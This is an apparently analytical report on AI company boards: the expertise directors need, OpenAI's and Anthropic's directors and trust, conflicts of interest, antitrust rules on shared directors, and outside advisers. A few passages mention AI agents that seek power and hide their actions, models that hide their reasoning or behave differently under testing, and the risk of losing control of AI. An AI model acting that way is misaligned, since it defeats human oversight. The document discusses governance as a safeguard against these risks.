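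Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason for withholding evidence from directors than from the public, because directors owe the company a duty of loyalty. They can therefore ask for evidence the public cannot see, but this helps only if some of them can interpret it.

### What everyone needs and what specialists add

Every director of an AI company should know what the company promises in its safety policy, what each threshold triggers and which decisions come to the board. They should be able to read an estimate with a range around it, and understand why passing a test is weaker evidence than it sounds. They should also know how a test can miss an ability, though they don't need to be able to design tests. Most importantly, they should notice when a manager answers a different question from the one they asked. None of this requires a technical degree, but directors do need time to study long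 documents, such as the 186-page August report.

A board needs specialists to follow up on managers' answers. If a director asks whether the testers tried hard enough, a manager might reply that they used the company's standard tools and 200 attempts per task. Only someone who knows the field can say whether that is a lot. It also takes a specialist to judge whether an index suits its purpose, whether a training method might teach a model to hide its reasoning, and whether a list of security controls has an obvious gap. Few people know both AI evaluation and computer security well, so a board probably needs at least two specialists.

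If a board has only one specialist, the other directors can outvote a warning they do not understand, especially if the chief executive gives a fluent reply. They can also accept whatever the specialist says, which makes the board's judgment only as good as one person's. If the specialist has a 90% chance of noticing a serious flaw in a test and everyone else defers, the board misses one flaw in ten. A second, equally good specialist who makes unrelated mistakes would cut that to one in a hundred, but two people who trained in the same laboratory would probably miss many of the same flaws.

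Research on hospital boards and on cybersecurity specialists supports the same conclusion, though applying it to AI companies is an inference. An AI company's board could reduce deference to its specialist by having a non-specialist explain the case for a release in their own words before the vote, and by asking the specialist for the best argument against the specialist's own view.

### Machine-learning skill or risk-management experience

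The people who choose an AI company's directors have to decide how much weight to give each background. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and notes that it had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it. A defender could reply that the trustees mostly choose directors, which takes good judgment of people, and that the directors themselves should have the technical knowledge.

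The argument for having machine-learning researchers on the board is that technical choices affected whether Anthropic seemed to be near its threshold. These included the baseline, the set of models and the use of tests that were no longer informative. A risk manager without technical training might have accepted the company's summary. Researchers may also command more respect from managers who are researchers. This is an inference from audit committees, where status seemed to matter.

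The argument for risk managers is that many of the known failures had little to do with machine learning. An internal auditor could have found the miscounted survey answer, the conversations that the filters did not cover and the unintended internet access. But the known failures may not be representative, because ordinary failures are easier to discover and explain. A subtle error in an alignment test might go unnoticed and so never be counted.

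Technical skill does not guarantee good forecasts either. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. If most researchers shared that view, adding more of them to a board would not have corrected it. A risk manager would not have predicted the speed-up any better, but might have asked what the company would do if the forecast was too low.

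The SEC's argument that directors with broad skills can often oversee cybersecurity is weaker for AI, because AI has fewer established standards for a generalist to hold managers to.

Evidence from banking offers some support for having risk managers on the board, though again only by inference. Researchers who understand a model well might approve it too readily, like the financial experts on the boards of riskier US banks. But knowing finance differs from knowing machine learning, and the more encouraging studies of risk management at banks provide little evidence about directors' own knowledge.

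The expertise a board needs depends on what is likely to go wrong. If managers unknowingly rely on a flawed test, only a technical specialist will catch it. If managers report the uncertainty candidly but the board approves the risk anyway, it may need someone with experience of saying no. In August 2026, any careful reader could have seen that Anthropic's private report was less confident than the public one, but judging whether the figure of 1.97 was too low took technical knowledge. A seven-member board with two AI specialists, a security expert and an experienced safety manager would cover most of these needs and leave three seats for everything else, including the audit committee.

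## Whom AI companies have recruited to their boards

Since 2024, OpenAI has recruited a former intelligence chief, two AI safety researchers and several financiers to its boards. Anthropic has mostly chosen business leaders from outside AI. The two safety researchers oversee OpenAI's work from the board of the nonprofit that controls it, but neither has a vote on the board of the company that builds the models.

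### OpenAI's board before and after November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, whose board had six members in November 2023, down from nine at the start of the year. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur with a background in robotics. The board therefore knew a good deal about AI, but none of the outsiders had run a large company.

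On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI agreed to bring him back. Of the four who voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board.

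The next recruits had more experience of large organisations than of AI. In March 2024 OpenAI's board added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. Two specialists joined that summer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, had led the National Security Agency and the US military's Cyber Command, so he knew what foreign intelligence services can steal and how. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how attackers get round the safeguards of AI models. He became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

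In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two bank chief executives to its board, David Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, a US bank that looks after other institutions' assets. Taylor said their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027.

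Research on US banks found that some of the riskiest had the most financial experts, so there is little reason to assume that financiers will restrain a company. Vince was once chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, where he had to judge whether traders' positions were too large. That experience may be more useful for risk oversight than his present job.

### A second director who serves only the nonprofit

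OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after a year of reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group, including the power to appoint its directors. But the two boards had almost the same members, so the nonprofit's directors were largely supervising themselves.

OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general addressed part of this problem. It required the chair of the Safety and Security Committee to stay off the for-profit board and gave the OpenAI Foundation a year to add a second director who served only the nonprofit. In September 2026, shortly before that deadline, the Foundation appointed the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who seems to fill that seat. The Foundation links the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general only in general terms.

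Christiano is a full director of the Foundation and a member of the Safety and Security Committee. At OpenAI Group, the for-profit company, he is a non-voting observer, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he had joined both boards. An observer normally receives the board's papers and can speak at its meetings, but Christiano has no vote when OpenAI Group's board decides on a budget or a chief executive. He can still vote on the committee, which can stop a release, and he can help the Foundation choose OpenAI Group's directors.

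A clear advantage of the arrangement is that Christiano can concentrate on the nonprofit's mission, whereas a director of both boards also has to think about OpenAI Group's shareholders. But the for-profit board makes many of the ordinary business decisions that affect safety, such as how much computing power goes to alignment research.

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated frontier models for the US government. He is keeping a government post, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and model evaluations. Kolter specializes in attacks on AI systems, so he and Christiano are less likely to miss the same flaws than two researchers with the same training.

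### Christiano's estimate of the risk

The Foundation said it wanted people who were "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Christiano (2026) did so in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, writing that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, but described these figures as subjective beliefs without a precise model behind them. Together they imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years, so he evidently expects the danger to grow.

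Christiano's argument begins with AI systems that can do AI research. Each improvement would produce more and better automated researchers, which could make further improvements. He thinks this might bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made in almost a decade, though he is very unsure when it could start. Companies also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. Rapid progress would make this problem harder to solve and the consequences of failure worse.

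Christiano thinks a company can lower the risk on its own by improving its safeguards, slowing development where necessary and publishing its evidence. He said that joining OpenAI was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices in particular, and that outsiders should judge every AI company by behaviour and results they can verify.

New directors rarely publish such a bleak view of their own industry, and outsiders can compare the statement with the committee's later decisions. It may also affect Christiano's legal position, because Delaware courts can treat what an expert knew as evidence of bad faith, and a director who has written about a danger could hardly claim to have overlooked it.

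### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Two groups choose Anthropic's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading was due to begin, its seven co-founders would control the election of the remaining directors through a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote.

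Anthropic (2026) priced its offering at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion. The buyers have almost no say over the board, because their votes decide how the founders' share votes only if the founders cannot reach a majority (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it does not need a majority of independent directors.

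The Trust's majority has been less secure than it appears. In April 2026, when the board had seven members, Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the Trust were now in the majority. One of them, the software founder Jay Kreps, left on 22 May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that his seat was still empty on 7 October. With it empty, the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. The November filing describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the *authorised* board, which includes empty seats.

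| Director, October 2026 | Background | Elected by |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI researcher, Anthropic's chief executive | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | Anthropic's president | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Venture capital investor | Preferred shareholders |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Trust (inferred) |
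| Vas Narasimhan | Doctor, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | Trust |
| Vacant | – | Trust |

Anthropic did not say who had elected Liddell, but loops inferred that the Trust had. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, thought it more likely that Anthropic had counted Daniela Amodei among the Trust's directors when it announced that they formed a majority.

### Anthropic's reasons for its choices

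Anthropic has usually explained its choices by a candidate's experience of running organisations. When Kreps joined in 2024, Anthropic cited his experience of building technology companies and his knowledge of data infrastructure, which would help it serve business customers. Hastings, who joined in 2025, had turned Netflix from a DVD rental service into a global streaming company. Anthropic presented Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, as someone who helps organisations handle technology and governance well when the stakes are high. Nine months before Anthropic's own listing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) emphasised that he had played a key part in taking General Motors public.

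The case for Narasimhan had more to do with safety. According to Anthropic, Daniela Amodei pointed out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. A drug company must convince a regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, so missing evidence delays the launch. Someone used to that rule might ask why an AI company can release a model when its tests are inconclusive. But drug companies test a medicine for particular diseases on patients they can follow, and Narasimhan would still need help judging whether a model had behaved differently because it was being tested.

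The trustees come from still other fields. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026, and Anthropic hoped his judgment would help it anticipate how advanced AI affects workers and economies. The physicist Christopher Stubbs, who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence.

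Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports Daniela Amodei's view that Stubbs follows the evidence even when it contradicts his field. That quality could help offset assumptions experts share. Stubbs also uses AI in his research and has written about how to reproduce results when a model answers the same question in different ways. He had recently advised Harvard on AI, and The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that he helped the university get access to Claude.

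### Thirteen recruits by kind of expertise

The following table covers 13 outside directors who joined the two companies' boards between 2024 and September 2026, including some who have since left or become executives. It credits a person with a subject only if at least one of their jobs was mainly concerned with it:

- **Financial:** banking, investing or serving as a finance chief.
- **Risk management:** working in or running a company's risk function.
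- **Technology:** developing, researching or securing computer systems.
- **Safety:** preventing AI or other products from harming people, including testing medicines before sale.

Seats on boards and general experience as a chief executive do not count.

| Director | Company | Financial | Risk management | Technology | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | OpenAI | – | – | – | Medicines |
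| Nicole Seligman | OpenAI | – | – | – | – |
| Fidji Simo | OpenAI | – | – | Yes | – |
| Paul Nakasone | OpenAI | – | – | Yes | – |
| Zico Kolter | OpenAI (nonprofit only) | – | – | Yes | AI |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | OpenAI | Yes | – | – | – |
| David Vélez | OpenAI | Yes | – | – | – |
| Robin Vince | OpenAI | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI (nonprofit only) | – | – | Yes | AI |
| Jay Kreps | Anthropic | – | – | Yes | – |
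| Reed Hastings | Anthropic | – | – | Yes | – |
| Chris Liddell | Anthropic | Yes | – | – | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | Anthropic | – | – | – | Medicines |
| **Total** | | **4** | **1** | **6** | **4 (2 in AI)** |

Six of the 13 have a background in technology, but only two of those have worked mainly on making AI safe, and both are at OpenAI. Only Vince has worked in risk management. None has spent a career preventing accidents in a hazardous industry such as aviation or nuclear power.

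Who counts as an expert depends on the definition used, as it does in studies of other boards. Desmond-Hellmann and Narasimhan would no longer get credit for safety under a definition that excluded drug development. The claim that 13% of S&P 500 companies have a director with AI expertise rests on a loose definition, under which a seat on an AI company's board is enough. All 13 people would count as AI experts under that definition.

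The table also leaves out executives, who know the most about the models. Dario Amodei was a leading AI safety researcher before he co-founded Anthropic. His knowledge helps the board understand its decisions, but the board also has to supervise him.

### Boards of the larger technology companies

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also develop advanced models, but their boards oversee many other businesses. According to Alphabet's 2025 proxy statement, its chair was John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford University, and its directors included the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Frances Arnold and the former Federal Reserve vice chair Roger Ferguson. Microsoft's directors that year were mostly current or former chief executives and finance chiefs. Meta's were mostly company founders, executives and investors. No outside director on any of the three boards had made a career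 in AI safety research.

OpenAI is therefore unusual in having two. A company that earns most of its money from advertising or office software has less reason to appoint an alignment researcher to its board, although its models may be just as dangerous. Founders control the votes at Alphabet and Meta, so outside shareholders there could not force such an appointment.

### How candidates reach the board

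In a young field, founders know many of the specialists personally, and AI companies found several early directors through these connections. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose $30 million grant to OpenAI had earlier secured a board seat for one of its leaders. Christiano is a former OpenAI employee. Personal networks help companies quickly find people who understand the technology, but they also produce the kind of social ties that seem to make directors more lenient towards chief executives.

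Anthropic's Trust adds a step between the founders and the choice of directors. Its trustees elect their own successors, though Anthropic says they consult the company first. Trustees who know few AI researchers may look for directors among the executives and public figures they do know. One trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left the Trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive.

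Many listed companies use search firms to find directors, as the US Treasury did for the banks it had bailed out. These firms can look beyond the founders' acquaintances, but those that specialise in directors mostly know current and former executives. An AI company would probably have to ask them specifically for someone who has evaluated AI models.

Public authorities and lawsuits can also create board seats. OpenAI's agreement with California concerned a director's independence from the for-profit board, and OpenAI itself chose to fill the seat with an alignment researcher. Boeing's settlement with its shareholders instead loosely specified a director's background. Facebook, now Meta, had to create a privacy committee of independent directors under its 2019 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. An agreement that covered both independence and expertise would make it harder for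 a company to meet the terms by appointing a convenient candidate.

### Is Anthropic's Trust an AI safety body?

Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields of expertise. The original five trustees included Christiano and Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND and had worked on catastrophic risks. Matheny left in 2023 and Christiano in 2024, and the trustees who have joined since then are known for other work.

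Kingston, who commented before Stubbs's appointment, thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but had less expertise in alignment and loss of control. Stubbs's appointment does little to change this. In the trustees' favour, Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity. A trustee who takes a danger seriously may not be able to tell whether a company has tested for it properly, but has a reason to look for directors who can.

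Anthropic's account of the Trust's job partly explains these choices. Shah says the task is to appoint directors who will balance the company's commitments to shareholders with its public mission. Striking that balance takes judgment, independence and a reputation that executives respect, and Bernanke and Fontaine plausibly have all three. Anthropic justified Fontaine's appointment by citing AI's growing effect on national security, which is also a safety question if a foreign government might steal a model.

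If the trustees are generalists, however, the technical knowledge has to come from the directors they elect. So far the Trust has chosen two founders of technology companies, the head of a drug company and probably a finance chief, none of whom is an AI safety researcher. The Trust could have appointed one to the empty seat without displacing anybody.

The Trust's membership would matter less if the Trust had little power. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it will run the company only after enough founders have left. If he is right, the founders' attitude to safety matters more for now than the Trust's expertise, which would become critical once the founders are no longer there to explain the company's models.

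### Have specialist directors changed a decision?

There is little public evidence that directors of AI companies have overruled management. The clearest case is the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023, which the staff reversed within days. In an interview with Fortune (2026), a researcher who wrote a paper on directors who act as guardians of a company's mission argued that OpenAI's guardians had damaged the cause they meant to protect, because Altman stayed while the directors and leading researchers who cared most about safety left.

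This is a fair warning about acting without the support of staff and investors, but it does not show that safety expertise was to blame. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, they lacked the information they needed to apply whatever expertise they had. No one can know, either, which researchers would have stayed if the board had done nothing.

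OpenAI's present committee has greater formal power, since it can delay or stop a release. Kolter confirmed this power to the Associated Press in November 2025 but declined to say whether the committee had ever used it, because its proceedings are confidential. A committee that never blocked a release would still be hard to judge, because managers might fix problems early to avoid an objection. The ECB's few formal refusals are hard to interpret for the same reason.

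At Anthropic, the known cases of outsiders correcting the company mostly involve evaluators such as METR.

The companies could provide better evidence without revealing technical secrets by publishing how many releases their safety committees reviewed each year, how often the committees asked for more tests or a delay, and how often managers changed a plan as a result. The ECB already publishes similar totals for the conditions it imposes on bank directors. The companies' figures would not separate a specialist's influence from everyone else's, but an outside reviewer could do so using minutes that recorded who first raised each problem.

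## Conflicts of interest among AI experts

Most people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for the companies that build them, testing models under contract, or evaluating them for a government. That work often leaves them with shares, customers, duties or friendships that could affect their judgment as directors. An accountant can avoid this problem by joining the board of a company they have never worked for. This is harder for an AI expert, because few companies develop frontier models and one expert may have ties to several.

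| Tie | How it could affect a director's judgment |
|---|---|
| Past employment | Loyalty to former colleagues, a grudge, or a contract that limits criticism |
| Shares in the company | Delaying a release may cost the director money |
| Shares in a rival | Delaying a release may earn the director money |
| Research funding | A critical vote may endanger grants, computing power or early access to models |
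| Consulting or a start-up | The company may be the director's customer, supplier or competitor |
| Government post | The director may know rivals' secrets or advise on rules the company must follow |
| Friendship or family | Opposing managers may mean opposing a friend |

Some of these ties would make a director too strict. For example, a director whose start-up sells security tests gains when the board orders more of them. Managers can then dismiss even a sound warning as self-interested.

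Experts can also remain tied to a former employer after they leave. Paul Christiano signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement when he left the company in 2021, but did not discuss it publicly until readers of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* asked about it. One reader said the agreement included a lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relations with its staff and investors. Christiano confirmed signing it but disputed the legal analysis the reader relied on. He added that he owned no OpenAI shares and had owned none when he joined the government.

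### The ban on sharing directors with a competitor

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, prohibits one kind of conflict of interest by barring anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations at the same time. The Federal Trade Commission can order a company to remove a director who breaks the rule. Nobody has to prove that the shared director harmed competition, because the law is meant to prevent rivals from coordinating or exchanging secrets.

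The ban applies only if each company's capital, surplus and undivided profits exceed a threshold, which the FTC gives as $54,402,000 for 2026. It does not apply if the companies barely compete, meaning that:

- either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200,
- either company's competing sales are below 2% of its total sales, or
- each company's competing sales are below 4% of its total sales.

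A director who was eligible when elected has a year to leave if the companies later become competitors.

The ban on shared directors would stop one person from sitting on the for-profit boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, since most of what each company sells competes with the other's products. But a start-up can spend billions of dollars training a rival model and remain exempt until it has significant sales. A conglomerate with $300 billion in sales can also be exempt while earning almost $6 billion from competing products, because they make up less than 2% of its sales. Meyer (2023) reported in *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* that the ban covers only listed companies, but the statute has no such limit.

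The statute does not stop a director from owning shares in a rival or advising it. When Meyer wrote, Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board while his venture capital firm had invested in OpenAI, Mistral and Character AI, all competitors of Meta's AI products. Investors may still break the rule if they place their own people on rival boards. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), the two agencies argued that a company can serve on a board through a deputy, and that a non-voting observer sometimes counts as a director. By that reasoning, a venture fund with different partners on the boards of two AI developers could break the law if the partners act for the fund.

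The agencies also argued that sharing directors can be unfair competition even where the wording of section 8 does not cover it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the filing but would have left that argument out.

The agencies filed the statement in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Musk's side complained that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had sat on both companies' boards until March 2023, and that a Microsoft executive, Deannah Templeton, had observed OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. Microsoft then gave up the observer's seat, allegedly under pressure from antitrust authorities, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2024). The agencies took no position on the facts but warned that a resignation does not by itself end a section 8 claim, partly because a company can keep using secrets it has already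 learned.

The judge dismissed the claim anyway. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) explains that Hoffman and Templeton had both left before Musk's side raised it, so there was no current injury to remedy. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI and Microsoft were competitors under section 8 or whether an observer counts as a director. Musk lost at trial in May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

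Altman also told the court that certain investors would lose access to OpenAI's confidential information if they made non-passive investments in a competitor.

Companies often end shared directorships without a court ruling. The agencies said that the government had undone or prevented shared directorships involving at least two dozen companies in the few years before 2025. According to CDO Magazine, Justice Department official Andrew Forman had already said that the department was watching for AI rivals that share directors.

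### Reid Hoffman's departure from OpenAI

Hoffman said he was leaving OpenAI's board to avoid conflicts of interest. His venture capital firm, Greylock, was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools, and he had co-founded Inflection AI, which was working on similar technology (Malay Mail, 2023). He wondered whether his seat might appear to be "leading to differential economic advancement" (NECN), but said that OpenAI had avoided any conflicts so far.

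Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) reported that Altman had insisted on the departure. If so, the conflict gave a chief executive a respectable reason to remove a director who supervised him. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat although his company, Quora, runs a service that offers chatbots, including OpenAI's. Altman said D'Angelo had recused himself when appropriate and had offered to leave. Inflection was building its own models, which may have justified treating the two men differently, but a board should make that decision itself rather than leave it to the chief executive.

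The Semafor article argues that a start-up can be better off with a director who appears to have a conflict of interest than with an inexperienced board, and that Hoffman might have had the stature to prevent Altman's dismissal that November. Preventing it would count in his favour only if the dismissal was a mistake. Hoffman's main strength was his experience of building companies, so his case provides little evidence about the harm of losing a safety researcher.

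### Government work, customers and future jobs

Christiano has a conflict of interest between OpenAI and the US government, which he still advises on AI. According to the OpenAI Foundation, his recusal from government work on OpenAI also covers all model evaluations, presumably because a harsh finding about a rival's model could help OpenAI. The wider restriction is a significant loss, since evaluating frontier models was a central part of his government work.

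His recusal keeps OpenAI's interests out of government evaluations, but he still knows what he learned about other companies' models while testing them. Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies recruit from government and universities to influence regulation. These suspicions are hard to test because a company that sincerely wanted a better-informed board would approach the same people.

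Zico Kolter's conflict involves a supplier, the AI security company Gray Swan. Kolter lists himself as its co-founder and chief technical adviser, and as chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. According to AI Summit NY's *Gray Swan AI*, the company began by testing models for weaknesses on behalf of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Developers have cited its work in 11 recent system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, according to FinTech Global's *Gray Swan raises $40m to secure AI at the frontier*. Gray Swan advertises that it is "embedded in the safety process" before advanced models go live.

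Kolter therefore chairs a committee that may have to judge evidence his own company, Gray Swan, helped to produce. He might hesitate to anger OpenAI's managers, who could stop using Gray Swan, or he might overrate the kind of testing it sells. The same work keeps him up to date on how attackers break models, which is much of his value to the committee. The committee had four members in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). If he stepped out whenever it discussed Gray Swan's tests, it would lose its chair and an expert on that subject.

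Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar took a job at Anthropic months after joining its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company called an independent body when it announced his appointment in January (Anthropic, 2026). On 4 August the company named him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to its president, Daniela Amodei (Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*). He had taken charge of a Stanford research centre only a month earlier, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026).

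In less than seven months, Cuéllar went from helping to choose the directors who supervise Amodei to working for her. There is no public evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee. But other trustees now know such a move is possible, and one who hoped to make it would have a reason not to elect directors the managers disliked. The Trust also lost a member, and Kahn reported that the seat was still vacant in late October.

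### What each remedy costs

**Recusal** works well when a conflict is narrow, but badly when it covers the director's whole area of expertise. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment by campaigners, reports that D'Angelo, Altman and Greg Brockman owned shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A director with such shares can miss the discussion of the contract and still be useful on everything else. But Nell Minow, a corporate governance adviser, told Meyer that stepping out of particular votes would not be enough for directors with stakes in rival AI companies, because AI affects every part of a company's operations and strategy. If the only specialist in model evaluation leaves whenever the board discusses an evaluation, the board loses that expertise when it needs it most. A board with two specialists whose outside ties differ could still hear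 from one of them.

**Divestment** removes a director's financial interest and lets them take part in every decision. However, a former employee might have to give up most of their wealth for a part-time seat, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Other ties may remain. Dan Hendrycks, another co-founder of Gray Swan, chose to divest in 2024, but the company still listed him as an adviser.

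Investors often want directors to own shares, and MSCI counted a large shareholding in an AI expert's favour when it tested whether boards had integrated their experts. Owning shares gives a director a reason to protect other shareholders, but a much weaker reason to protect people outside the company.

**Cooling-off periods** make people wait before they move between a company and the body that oversees it. A one-year rule would have prevented Cuéllar's move in August 2026. It would also make a trustee's seat less attractive to researchers who may want to work for the company later. For employees who become directors, the main drawback is that their knowledge becomes outdated while they wait. Christiano had been away from OpenAI for five years when he joined its board. He had kept up with the field partly by evaluating models for the government, which created a new conflict.

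A director who serves only on the OpenAI Foundation's nonprofit board has no duty to the for-profit company's shareholders, but also has no vote on its business decisions. This arrangement doesn't address outside ties. Kolter, for example, holds a nonprofit-only seat and still has his role at Gray Swan. Only two of the Foundation's 11 directors serve the nonprofit alone, as *OpenAI Report Card* notes, so the other nine can outvote them.

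Trustees without equity do not profit when Anthropic's share price rises, but as Cuéllar's move shows, they can still benefit from the company in other ways. Strictly applied, the no-equity condition would exclude former employees who kept their shares, who are among the people who know Anthropic's models best. Outsiders must rely more on what the company tells them. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the trustees can request information, but the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality. Trustees serve one-year terms, so their colleagues can replace someone who pays too little attention. They must also consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, which gives a trustee who wants to be reappointed a reason to maintain good relations with them.

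### Strict rules or loose ones

Supporters of strict rules say that directors with a stake in a competitor should choose one company and leave the other. Minow and Charles Elson, another governance specialist, took this view in Meyer's article. A recused director has still read the board's papers and may know both companies' secrets.

David Berger, a Silicon Valley lawyer who helped design Anthropic's Trust, told Meyer that companies often invite such directors because they know the industry well. In his view, a company has to decide whether that knowledge is worth the risk, and whether it trusts the person not to misuse what they learn. Outsiders cannot easily check whether that trust is justified. Meyer reported that US listed companies do not have to disclose directors' interests in competitors in their proxy statements.

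Some critics object to any affiliation. One AI safety researcher, commenting on Christiano's statement, wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some experts to join powerful institutions and argue from inside, giving up their public voice, while others stay independent.

The evidence that bankers on company boards tended to favor their own employers supports being strict about current business ties, but does not show that a job someone left years ago has the same effect. A company could therefore refuse directors who have a large stake in a rival, accept former employees who have sold their shares, and publish every director's outside interests. Cases such as Kolter's would still be hard, because the tie is also a source of current knowledge.

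The downside of strict conflict-of-interest rules depends on how many qualified people have no serious conflict, and nobody seems to have published a count. MSCI counted only people already on company boards and did not require experience with frontier models. Readers of Christiano's statement struggled to name another independent researcher who wrote as much from a similar viewpoint, but they were looking for a commentator rather than a director. A researcher could start by listing everyone who has published evaluations of frontier models and recording their employers, shares and funding. Some of that information is private, so the count would probably overstate how many are free of conflicts.

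## Outside advisers and director training as substitutes for expert directors

A company that cannot find a qualified director without serious conflicts of interest can hire an outside adviser to examine a risk for the board, or train the directors it already has. Either is usually easier than adding a director, but the directors who vote will still not be specialists.

### How a board hires a technical adviser

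Suppose the safety committee of a frontier AI company wants a second opinion on whether a new model has crossed a capability threshold. If managers arrange it, the adviser will be working for the people whose conclusion is in question, and an adviser who hopes for more work from them has a reason to please them. The committee should therefore choose the adviser and set the fee itself, even though the company pays.

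The committee also has to write the adviser's brief. An adviser asked to review the company's test results may only check that the scores support the conclusion. If the committee wants to know whether the model has an ability that the tests missed, the adviser will need to run new tests. That requires access to the model without its filters, the raw records of earlier tests, and the staff who ran them, preferably without a manager present.

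The report should go to the committee and the managers at the same time. Managers can reasonably correct factual errors, but if only they see the first draft, the directors will not know what changed.

Under section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee of a company listed in the US can hire any lawyers and other advisers it considers necessary, and the company must pay them what the committee decides is appropriate. A safety or technology committee generally has only the powers its board has given it.

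### Delaware's protection for directors who rely on experts

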